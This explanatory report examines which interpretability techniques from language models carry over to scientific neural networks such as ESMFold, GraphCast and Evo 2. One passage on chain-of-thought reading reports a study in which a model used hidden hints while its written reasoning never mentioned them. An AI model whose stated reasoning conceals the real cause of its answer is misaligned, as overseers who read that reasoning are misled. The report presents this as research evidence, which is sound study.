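# Interpreting scientific neural networks: which methods from language models carry over, and what funders can do

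## What scientific models are and how their structure differs from language models

Scientific models are neural networks that researchers train on measurements or simulations of nature rather than mainly on human text. AlphaFold and ESMFold predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein, GraphCast and Aurora forecast the weather, Evo 2 models DNA, and scGPT predicts how active each gene is in a single cell. Many of these networks predict well, but it is much harder to say what they have learned about proteins or the atmosphere, because it is stored in millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Interpretability is the study of how those numbers produce an answer, and most of its current tools come from work on large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

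In February 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published *Beyond AlphaFold*, a report on how to fund scientific models. IFP uses the name "natural law models" for scientific models built to learn the phenomenon behind their data. It argues that interpreting them can draw on language-model research but will also need new methods, "since the models differ in structure", and it wants funders to pay for that work as well as for new models. IFP makes this argument in one sentence, without an example, and says in a footnote elsewhere that natural law models often use the transformer, the design behind language models. The claim is plausible but imprecise, so it needs a closer look at how the structures differ and which interpretability tools those differences hinder.

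### Networks, activations and transformers

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights. The network multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats the process on the results. Each round is a layer. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) contrasts this approach with conventional forecasting software, into which meteorologists program the physical processes they know about. A trained network can use any regularity in the weather record, including ones no meteorologist has described.

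Interpretability researchers mostly study a network's intermediate results. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each unit of its input. The small version of GraphCast covers the globe with 10,242 points and computes 512 numbers for each point 16 times, which comes to almost 84 million numbers for one six-hour forecast. Each of the 512 numbers need not mean anything by itself. A property such as humidity may correspond to a weighted combination of many of them, which is a direction in the space of possible activations.

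In a language model the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer layer does two things to their activations. The first operation, attention, moves information between tokens. For tokens i and j the layer derives a "query" vector qᵢ and a "key" vector kⱼ from their activations and computes the score ⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩/√d, where d is the length of the two vectors. High scores mean that token i takes in more information from token j. Then a small network processes each token's activation on its own. Both operations add their result to the existing activation and do not replace it, so that each step has the form

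xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ).

After the last layer the model converts the activation of the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

Scientific models share much of this structure. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) write the same additive equation for three weather models: GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. In these models, an encoder first turns weather maps into activations, and a decoder at the end turns activations back into maps.

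### Where the structures part

The differences lie in what the activations belong to, how they exchange information, and what the network produces from them.

| Model | What an activation belongs to | How activations exchange information | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | A token | Attention | Probabilities for the next token |
| ESMFold | A residue (one amino acid in the chain), or a pair of residues | Attention and exchange between the two sets, in repeated passes | 3D coordinates |
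| GraphCast | A node of a mesh over the globe | Message passing | Weather fields |
| Aurora | A patch of a latitude–longitude–height grid | Attention within local windows, at several resolutions | Weather fields |
| Evo 2 | A DNA base | Mostly convolutions, some attention | Probabilities for the next base |
| scGPT | A gene | Attention | Expression levels |

Residue pairs are the least like anything in a language model. ESMFold keeps one vector of 1,024 numbers per residue, much as a language model keeps one vector per token, but it also keeps a vector of 128 numbers for every pair of residues. A protein of 300 residues therefore has 300 residue vectors and 90,000 pair vectors. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into separate features. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the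 protein's length, they trained the pair version with a separate recipe and on far fewer proteins. They also had to rewrite the prompt that a language model uses to name the features, since the existing prompt described the surroundings of one residue, whereas a pair feature represents a relation between two.

Text, proteins and DNA are sequences, but the data for a single cell are a list of genes with an activity level for each, and the list has no natural order. The designers of a single-cell model have to impose an order or do without one. Either way, observations such as "this feature becomes active just after that word", which are routine in work on text, lose their meaning.

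The models also differ in how their units exchange information. GraphCast uses message passing along edges, the lines that connect the nodes of its mesh. Some edges are short, and others span large parts of the globe. In each step, the model updates a vector for every edge using the nodes at its ends, then updates every node using its incoming edges. The designers fixed these connections in advance, whereas attention computes for each input how much information each token takes from each other token.

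Evo 2 relies mostly on convolutions. In its simplest form a convolution computes

yₜ = Σₖ hₜ₋ₖ xₖ,

so the influence of position k on position t depends on the distance between them and not on what stands there. The content comes back in because the model multiplies the filtered values by other values that it computes from the same input. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, describe filters of three lengths: a few bases, a hundred or so, and the whole sequence. In the 7-billion-parameter models they tested, only five attention operators sit among the convolutional blocks. A researcher who wants to know which bases influenced which cannot simply look up attention scores, because most of the network has none. The reason for the design is cost. Attention computes a score for every pair of positions, and, as the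 review *Transformer models in genomics* explains, that expense led developers to other operators for very long stretches of DNA.

ESMFold also runs its 48 blocks more than once, which is known as recycling. After the activations go through the blocks, a further module turns them into a predicted shape, and the model feeds this prediction back in and runs the same blocks again. "Block 20" therefore refers to several points in the calculation. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, switched recycling off to keep their experiments tractable, which reduced accuracy only slightly on the short proteins they studied. Liu and colleagues collected activations from two different passes and found that the number of passes made little difference. These results suggest that recycling complicates interpretation but doesn't prevent it, at least for ESMFold.

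### Output without words, and checks from outside

Unlike language models, scientific models do not produce words. When a researcher alters an activation in a language model, anyone can read the effect in the text it generates. Altering an activation in ESMFold changes a set of coordinates, and Lu and colleagues needed a separate program, DSSP, to decide whether the altered protein contained the motif they were looking for. Naming features also takes outside help. Liu and colleagues used a language model to name them, and gave it annotations of each residue's exposure to water, contacts, and entry in a database of protein functions. This works well for properties that biologists have already catalogued. A feature that isn't in the catalogue is likely to get a vague or wrong name, which is a problem if the unknown features are the interesting ones.

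When Beylich and colleagues sent the activations of an early layer of a weather model to its decoder, they got a weather map. A meteorologist can learn much more from that map than a linguist can from a language model's rough early guess at the next word.

The other difference favours the sciences. In some domains, researchers can check a finding against known laws or experiments, whereas language has no comparable equation for a concept such as irony. For instance, away from the equator and over large distances, the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel, so the wind blows almost along lines of equal pressure. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. Beylich and colleagues measured the ratio of unbalanced to balanced wind at every depth of the three models they studied. At large scales, the ratio was 0.2 or less from the earliest layers in GraphCast and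 Aurora, and fell from 0.3 to 0.2 in ArchesWeather. This test is useful but limited, because the training data also show this balance, so a model could reproduce it without computing anything that resembles the two forces.

Not every field has enough established knowledge to check a model's features against. Biologists understand gene regulation only in part, so they may have nothing to compare a single-cell model's feature with. The training data can also be flawed. IFP notes that ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which many forecasting models train, forces a physics-based simulation to fit observations and may break conservation laws in the process. A model trained on ERA5 could learn any such errors.

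### A matter of degree

Scientific models and language models overlap. ESM-2, the protein model whose output ESMFold takes as its starting point, is a language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids instead of hidden words. Designs also vary widely within a single field. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) compares five DNA models: a standard transformer, a transformer combined with an image-style network, a model built on long convolutions, one that carries a compressed summary along the sequence, and one that mixes convolutions with a little attention.

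How much a model's architecture differs from a transformer is also a poor guide to how hard a tool will be to apply. Sparse autoencoders need only a model's activations, whatever its architecture. Evo 2 is mostly not a transformer, but the interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Interpreting Evo 2* that it trained sparse autoencoders on the model's layer 26, using techniques it had developed on language models, and found many features that match known biological concepts.

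Tools that follow a calculation through the network are more sensitive to its layout, and they can reverse the order of difficulty, making transformers harder to work with than graph networks. Beylich and colleagues adapted a language-model technique in which a "translator", a matrix plus an offset, converts an activation from the middle of the network into the form the decoder takes as input. GraphCast, the graph network, needed one translator per step because its mesh and the length of its vectors stay the same throughout. The transformers Aurora and ArchesWeather were harder because they shrink the grid and enlarge it again, and because they have skip connections, which carry detailed early activations past the middle of the network. Aurora's deepest layers needed three translators in a row, with the model's own enlarging steps in between. Translating straight to the end gave worse results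 because it ignored the detail that the skip connections carry.

IFP's claim holds in a narrower form. New methods are needed where an existing tool depends on a feature that differs in scientific models (pairs, changing resolution, missing attention scores), but many tools don't depend on these features. Some of the replacements may already exist outside language-model research. For example, *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) analyses a graph-based weather model with mathematics that forecasters developed to merge observations into their simulations. Existing methods are also incomplete for language models themselves. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current approaches typically explain only a narrow subset of a language model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

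### Three reasons to look inside

Researchers interpret scientific models with three aims that are easy to confuse, and whether a method has worked depends on which one it was meant to serve.

One aim is to check that a model is right for the right reasons. A weather service, for example, would want to know whether a forecast relies on something that will still hold in a storm unlike any in the training data. According to Beylich and colleagues, weather models may be interpolating between past situations, implicitly solving the known equations, or using a new representation of the physics. Even a finding that a model relies on a shortcut is useful for this aim, because users then know when to distrust it.

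Another reason to interpret a scientific model is to improve it. AI weather forecasts tend to be too smooth, and developers often cannot tell where in the network the fine detail is lost. An interpretation that locates the fault succeeds if the repaired model forecasts better, even if nobody learns any meteorology from it.

The most ambitious aim is to learn something new about nature, but model builders have not been testing for it. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) observes that most scientific models are benchmarked as predictors for particular tasks, rather than as sources of new concepts. Discovery also needs a different kind of evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish learning how a network computes from learning about the domain it was trained on. A network may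 reach correct answers in a way unrelated to the real-world entities and processes that generated its data. Researchers therefore have to treat what they find inside it as a hypothesis about nature and test it with new measurements or experiments, preferably without using the model.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability research studies the model, not the world, and that the usual bottleneck is that models which predict well often have not learned the mechanism. They conclude that researchers have to build explanatory structure in during training because they cannot extract it afterwards. Hu and colleagues would agree that a model may lack the mechanism, but they leave that to be settled case by case. If Posner and colleagues are right about a given model, better tools will not extract a new law from it, but finding out that the law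 is missing would still be very useful to anyone who relies on the model's predictions.

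## The techniques developed for language models and what each assumes

To find out whether a model has learned a mechanism, researchers have to start with its activations. If a technique for reading activations assumes something that is true of sentences but not of weather maps, it can fail on a weather model regardless of what the model has learned.

The techniques also support claims of different strength. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of how the network computes with it. Reading a property from activations supports a claim near the bottom of this scale. A claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

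### Linear probes

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has named in advance, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a residue is part of a helix. The researcher collects activations, labels each one, and fits

ŷ = w · x + b,

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no property, a further function squeezes ŷ into a probability. If the formula predicts the property on activations that played no part in the fitting, the information is there, and w is a direction that carries it. A simpler version takes the average activation of examples with the property, subtracts the average of examples without it, and uses the difference as the direction.

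Probes assume that there is one activation for each labelled unit and that the property varies along a straight line in activation space. Labels are often easier to get in science than in language. For example, the ERA5 weather dataset gives a temperature for every point on the globe. The straight-line assumption is less reliable, because some properties, such as wind direction and time of year, are circular, and the researcher has to know to fit their sine and cosine instead.

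A probe can also succeed on information that the model never learned. Researchers can check for this with an untrained-model control, which repeats the analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the model. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of networks trained on written records of chess games. A probe for castling rights (whether a player may still make a certain king move) scored 0.89 on a network with random weights, because those rights correlate with the move number and the way the record is written. The control matters even more for scientific models, because their inputs are often the quantities of interest. A random network that receives temperatures passes on a scrambled version of them, and a probe may well recover the temperatures from it.

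Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is available. The network may make no use of it.

### Activation patching

Patching tests for use. Take two sentences, one in which Anna gets the keys and one in which Peter does, both ending just before the name of the person who now has them. The researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations. Then they run the Peter sentence again, but overwrite one activation, at one layer and one token, with its counterpart from the Anna sentence. If the model now answers "Anna", that activation carried the information. A common measure is

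effect = (m_patched − m_Peter) / (m_Anna − m_Peter),

where m is how strongly the model prefers "Anna" to "Peter". A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it moved the answer all the way. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the information travels.

The method doesn't require a transformer, but it needs two inputs that differ in one controlled respect and otherwise line up unit by unit, and a number m that captures the change of interest. Weather maps line up because they share a grid, but raising the humidity in one place can produce a state that no real atmosphere would be in, and the model may react to that rather than to the humidity itself. Two proteins of different lengths don't line up. Choosing m is also harder when the output is a whole map or a shape, because different measures may point to different layers.

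### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to supply the hypotheses that probes and patching need, by listing features that nobody has named. Researchers use them because a network can represent more properties than an activation has numbers, by giving the properties overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it makes single numbers respond to several unrelated properties. If only a few properties are present at a time, it may still be possible to tell which ones.

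Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the equations of the common TopK design:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The result, z, contains the strength of each active feature and zeros for the rest. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. The b terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over many activations.

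Suppose the activation is x = (4, 3, 1, 6), there are eight features, and K = 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the offsets be zero and the encoder score each feature by taking the dot product of x with the feature's own direction.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 6 | yes |
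| 5 | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 5 | yes |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) | 4.4 | |
| 7 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0 | |
| 8 | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) | 4.2 | |

The reconstruction is

x̂ = 6 · (0, 0, 0, 1) + 5 · (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) = (4, 3, 0, 6).

The reconstruction leaves out the 1 in the third position, so its squared error is 1. The squared length of the activation x is 62, so two features account for more than 98% of it.

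If K is 3, adding feature 3 would make the reconstruction perfect, but feature 6 has a higher score and is selected instead. The reconstruction becomes (4, 3, 3.52, 8.64) and the squared error rises to about 13.3. Feature 6 has a score of 4.4, but 3.6 of that comes from its overlap with feature 4, which is already active. Eight directions in a four-dimensional space cannot all be perpendicular, so some interference is unavoidable. A trained encoder reduces it by learning rows and offsets that differ from the feature directions.

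Real dictionaries are much larger. Shi and colleagues mention one for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which about 12 million ever became active.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can take activations from any architecture, but one of its assumptions is that only a few properties are present at once. This is reasonable for text, because any given topic is absent from most sentences. In the atmosphere, however, every point always has a temperature, a pressure and a wind. Training penalizes a feature whenever it is active, so a feature for one of these quantities would be penalized on every input. The SAE may instead leave the quantity in its reconstruction error or split it into ranges, with a separate feature for each.

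The other assumption is that each property has a single direction. Shi and colleagues review work on language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle and the number of characters in a line follows a curve. SAEs tend to cover such shapes with many features, each responding to a short stretch, so someone who examines one of those features may miss the curve. Continuous and periodic quantities are common in the sciences, so this problem should be more common there.

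In the chess study, SAEs trained on the real network clearly beat the untrained-model control. On a measure of how well single features identify facts about the board, the best SAEs scored 0.48 and the control scored 0.11. When the researchers rebuilt the board from the more precise features, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures. The SAEs found real information, but less than linear probes, which require the researcher to know in advance what to look for.

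### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the network, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder imitates one step of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it as a model that takes the input to a layer's MLP (the small network that processes each token separately) and predicts the MLP's output, again through a few active features.

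This makes connections between features easy to calculate. If feature i in an early layer has strength zᵢ and writes direction dᵢ, and feature j in a later layer reads direction eⱼ, then i contributes

zᵢ ⟨dᵢ, eⱼ⟩

to the score of j along the direct path. The second factor comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every input. The formula works because layers add their outputs to a running total. With an ordinary SAE, the path would go through the MLP's own nonlinear function, and the connection would change from input to input.

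Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a cross-layer version, for which *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software. Here a feature that the transcoder reads at layer k can write to layer k and to all later ones:

ŷₗ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} zₖ,

where ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer l. The point is to represent a feature that persists through ten layers once instead of ten times.

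For circuit tracing, researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoders and draw a graph of which features contributed to which, from the input to the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this replacement model keeps the attention patterns from the original run fixed and adds a correction for the error at each layer. It therefore gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt, but partly because of corrections that nobody can interpret. Shi and colleagues report that in Anthropic's test on an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, ran through these corrections, compared with 63% when each layer had a separate transcoder. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that their graphs provided satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

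The additive structure is widespread outside text, but two other assumptions cause trouble there. The first is that the computation worth explaining happens in the MLPs, and that the movement of information between units can be held fixed. In ESMFold, the exchange of information between the residue and pair representations is much of what a biologist would want explained. GraphCast's connections are already fixed, but it computes each message with a network that takes input from the nodes at both ends of an edge, and that network would need its own transcoder.

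The second assumption is that a sparse imitation can be accurate enough, and experiments on images give some reason for doubt. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier stayed close to its normal performance when transcoders replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for every patch of the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on an image generator with separate streams for the picture and the prompt. The normalised error was 0.04 to 0.30 for the picture and 0.001 to 0.011 for the prompt. The larger error for the picture doesn't prove that images are less sparse than text, because the picture stream also does most of this model's computation, while the prompt stream mostly passes information along.

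### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation during a run,

x′ = x + αd,

or sets the strength of an SAE feature to a chosen value. If raising a supposed "rabbit" feature makes a language model write about rabbits, the feature influences the output in the way its name suggests.

Steering assumes that someone can judge both the intended change and any damage. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, summarised by Shi and colleagues, a language model scored steered answers for fluency, for following the instruction, and for containing the concept. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, steering with the difference between averages scored 0.239, and steering with SAE features scored 0.165. Some of the poor SAE result came from picking the wrong features. When Jørgensen and Hansen later chose the features with the help of labelled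 examples, they got much closer to a fine-tuned model, though still not to prompting.

Prompting is the strongest alternative to SAEs, but most scientific models take no written instructions, so it can't be used on them. Researchers can still use the difference between averages, which takes almost no compute.

Damage is harder to notice outside text, and it can be common in image generators. Cassano and colleagues, also covered in Shi and colleagues' survey, examined published methods for erasing a concept from image generators by turning SAE features down. A judge model found visible faults in 43% to 61% of the resulting pictures, compared with 1% or 2% normally. When the researchers used one method's features only to locate the concept, then replaced the patches where it appeared, faults fell from 57% to 16%. The features had correctly identified where the concept was, but turning them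 down pushed the activations outside the generator's normal range.

### Automatic labelling

Nobody can interpret millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. An explainer model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and writes a description of the feature. A judge model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. The description gets a higher score when these predictions are more accurate.

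A feature that is active on one token in ten thousand may not appear in the judge's sample, which leaves its description untested. Zhang and Wang found that the features with the largest share of the total activity were harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicated each other, which an average over all features hides.

People also find patterns too easily. In a 2021 study that Shi and colleagues cite, annotators looked at the sentences that most activated single coordinates of a language model and saw a pattern in 80% of the sets. They saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions and in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

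Labels also don't help much in predicting what a feature does. In a small test that Anthropic's researchers reported in May 2026, a language model had to pick which of three to five similar features would steer a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw the passages that activated each feature. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the features' later connections and the words they promoted.

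Labelling assumes that a person, or a model trained on human writing, can read the examples. Photographs can be easier to read than text. Zhang and Wang argue that a patch of a photograph has only a few related meanings, whereas a word such as "Socrates" can be a name, the subject of a premise or just the start of a sentence. But when the examples are mesh points or gene activities, the label can only be as good as the map or annotations that come with them.

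### Methods that need a model that speaks

Some methods have no counterpart in a weather model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this chain of thought for signs of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers can also ask a language model about a concept and record its activations while it replies. A third method finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the direction in its activations that makes that word more likely. A protein or weather model cannot explain its output in words. Evo 2 has a vocabulary, but it consists of DNA bases, so the third method would give only a handful of directions, compared with tens of thousands in a language model, where each is tied to a word with a meaning.

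Lacking written reasoning to study may matter less than it seems, because a model can make up its written reasoning. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small language model to use hints hidden in multiple-choice questions. It got 98% right with hints and 38% without, but never mentioned the hints in its reasoning. Researchers who study language models therefore need evidence from activations as well.

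### Doubts about dictionaries and circuits

Since 2025, researchers have questioned whether SAEs and transcoders find anything that is really in a language model. One concern is that SAEs can get good scores too easily. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues froze part of an SAE at its random starting values, or let those values change only slightly, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for normal SAEs.

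The same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Two common SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions, so low error alone doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. The TopK design recovered nearly all of them, but when some features occurred far more often than others, which is more realistic, recovery ranged from 7% to 43% depending on the design. Some tests are harder to pass. When Makelov and colleagues tried to control a specific behaviour of the language model GPT-2 small by editing a few features, dictionaries with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones.

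Another concern is that a second training run gives different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random initialization. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million, only 22,000 did, or roughly 2%. Smaller dictionaries can agree much better. Shi and colleagues cite two SAEs with 3,072 features each, in which 94% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other, although that study compared only the directions features write, not those they read. They also cite evidence that unstable features matter little individually and tend to fall into the same subspaces every time. A researcher could then rely on the subspace rather than on individual features.

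Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in most of their training set-ups, more than half of the stable features were copies of neurons, the individual units of the MLP that the transcoder was supposed to improve on. Across 13 openly available transcoders, such copies typically accounted for about half or more of the activity in late layers. They also accounted for nearly all of the similarity between how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input. That similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The neuron copies alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

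Transcoders can still find features that single neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. Transcoder features for "red" also combined several neurons that each had other meanings. Early layers contained few neuron copies, and the main results cover only dense language models with one transcoder per layer. Still, the study suggests that researchers studying any scientific model could start by examining its most active neurons, treating positive and negative activity as separate features. This takes little compute, and they would train a dictionary only if it wasn't enough.

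This runs against earlier evidence. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAE features score well above neurons on automatic labelling and that transcoders do better still. Both results can be right, because Shabalin and Piotrowski find that neurons match transcoder features when only the strongest activations are counted but fall behind when weaker ones are included.

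Cross-layer transcoders may misrepresent the order of a model's steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy network that computes a logical formula through known intermediate results. If A leads to B and B leads to C, the transcoder may show A leading directly to both B and C. The output is still right, but B's role in producing C is missing. Training encourages this because an early feature that is already active can write to later layers with little added penalty, whereas a new feature at a later layer counts against the sparsity limit. This is a serious fault for science, because a researcher checking whether a model computes forces before motion could get a graph without forces even when the model does compute them.

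Better training has answered part of the criticism. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets all layers share one budget of active features, so that harder layers can use more. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, this left 27.07% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.17% for the standard method. The resulting graphs also ran less through error terms. The gain was small in the hardest middle layers, where giving every layer the same budget left more than 40% unexplained and sharing the budget lowered that by less than two points. A smaller error also doesn't show that the steps are right. The new method still gives early layers more features than their difficulty calls for and takes them away from the last layers, which fits the shortcut that the critics describe.

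### The case for using autoencoders to discover unknowns

Peng and colleagues reply to the negative results by distinguishing two kinds of task. In the first, which includes concept detection and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance. SAEs do badly at these tasks. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the activations themselves. This is unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

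In other tasks, the goal is to discover the concept. Peng and colleagues' main example is finding out what makes people click on a headline. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. A probe cannot do this because researchers have to choose the concept before they train it.

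Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery. Once someone suggests that headlines about protest get more clicks, researchers can label every headline for protest directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. An SAE feature that misses half of the protest headlines would be a poor detector, but it can still suggest the right hypothesis. Differences between training runs matter less for the same reason, since a hypothesis suggested by only one run can still be correct. But because features are unreliable, failing to find a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

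The argument is convincing for text, and it carries over to science with a reservation. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar, as protest is. Their check depends on that familiarity, because someone has to recognise the concept in new data. If a feature in a scientific model corresponds to something without a name, a language model can't mark it in other examples, so the researcher has to find a formula or an experiment that measures it. With millions of candidate features, some will also match any target by chance, so the test has to use fresh data.

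Some cases fall between the two kinds of task. Shi and colleagues describe one in which Marks and colleagues took a classifier meant to recognise professions that relied on gender instead. A person read the 67 SAE features that influenced it and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% in one model, while switching off 55 random features changed nothing. In a second, larger model, accuracy rose less, from 18.2% to 50.0%. A weather service checking a forecasting model for shortcuts would want to do something close to this, provided that a meteorologist can read the features.

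The table sets out each technique's requirements and its weak points.

| Technique | What it assumes | What weakens outside text | Main doubt from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A named property, labels, a straight direction | Periodic quantities; inputs that already contain the answer | The model may not use what the probe reads |
| Activation patching | Matched inputs that line up; one number for the change | Physically impossible inputs; proteins of different lengths | The result depends on the chosen pair and measure |
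| Sparse autoencoder | Few properties present at once, each with its own direction | Quantities that are always present or vary continuously | High scores with random directions; features differ between runs |
| Transcoder and circuit tracing | Layers that add up; MLPs that do the main work; a small error | Models whose main work is exchange between units | Copies of neurons; missing intermediate steps |
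| Steering | An output in which people can judge both effect and damage | Distortions that nobody notices without a separate test | Simpler methods often work better |
| Automatic labelling | Examples that a person or language model can read | Data without words; properties without a name | Plausible labels for random directions |
| Reading the chain of thought | A model that writes out its reasoning | No counterpart | The reasoning can omit the real cause |

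## Protein language models: the closest relatives of text models

Protein language models should be the easiest scientific models to study with methods made for text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, or residue. ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, treats each letter as a token and processes the string with a transformer, so every layer holds one activation per residue. This setup doesn't require new methods. The difficulty is that a person can't tell what a string such as MKTAYIAK means without further information.

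### Training by filling gaps

As *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains, training hides about 15% of the residues in a sequence at random, and ESM-2 has to predict them from the others. If M is the set of hidden positions, training minimises

L = −Σ_{i ∈ M} log p(xᵢ | residues outside M),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct amino acid. Unlike most chatbots, ESM-2 uses the context on both sides of a gap. The training data contain sequences only, with no structures or functions.

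The best clue to a masked residue is sometimes a residue far away in the sequence, because the two touch in the folded protein. A mutation in one may survive only if the other changes to suit it, so the two vary together over evolution. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* measured how changing a residue alters ESM-2's predictions at other positions, and found that the model stores statistics of such pairs, much as simpler models of evolution do. ESM-2 recovered contacts best when it was given short stretches of sequence around them, which suggests that it stores common pairs of motifs rather than computing how a chain folds. A feature in ESM-2 is therefore primarily a pattern that evolution has preserved, and the model may not represent the physical reason for it.

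### Matching features to a database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. They collected activations from 5 million proteins and expanded each activation of 320 numbers into 10,240 features. They used the same method researchers use on text models, with a penalty on total activity instead of the TopK rule.

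Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, the curator-reviewed part of the protein database UniProt, to find out what the features meant. Its entries record which residues belong to a binding site, a structural motif or a domain (a section of the chain that folds and functions as a unit). For each feature, they checked whether the residues that activated it coincided with those annotated with any of 433 concepts, using 50,000 proteins.

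The usual scores had to be adapted for this. One feature is active at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. It never makes a mistake, yet it covers only 1.1% of the annotated residues. Simon and Zou therefore measured precision P as the share of active residues that carry the annotation, and recall R as the share of annotated domains with at least one active residue. The combined score is

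F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and the recombinase feature gets a recall of 1 instead of 0.011. A feature counted as matched if its F1 with some concept was above 0.5 both on the proteins used for choosing the pair and on a separate set.

By this standard, up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 single neurons (here, the individual numbers in the activation). The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15. The advantage of SAEs over neurons is real but smaller than these counts suggest. Part of the difference arises because the SAE has 10,240 features and the layer has only 320 neurons. Up to about 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with at most about 14% of the neurons. Simon and Zou also counted a neuron as active only at the high end of its range, so they would have missed a neuron that signals something with strongly negative values.

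Dictionary size can't explain the matches themselves. As a version of the untrained-model control, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained SAEs of the same size on the result. None of the features in these SAEs matched a biological concept, although hundreds each responded to a particular amino acid. A feature for a binding site is therefore much better evidence of what ESM-2 has learned than a feature for glycine.

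### One feature, from activation to label

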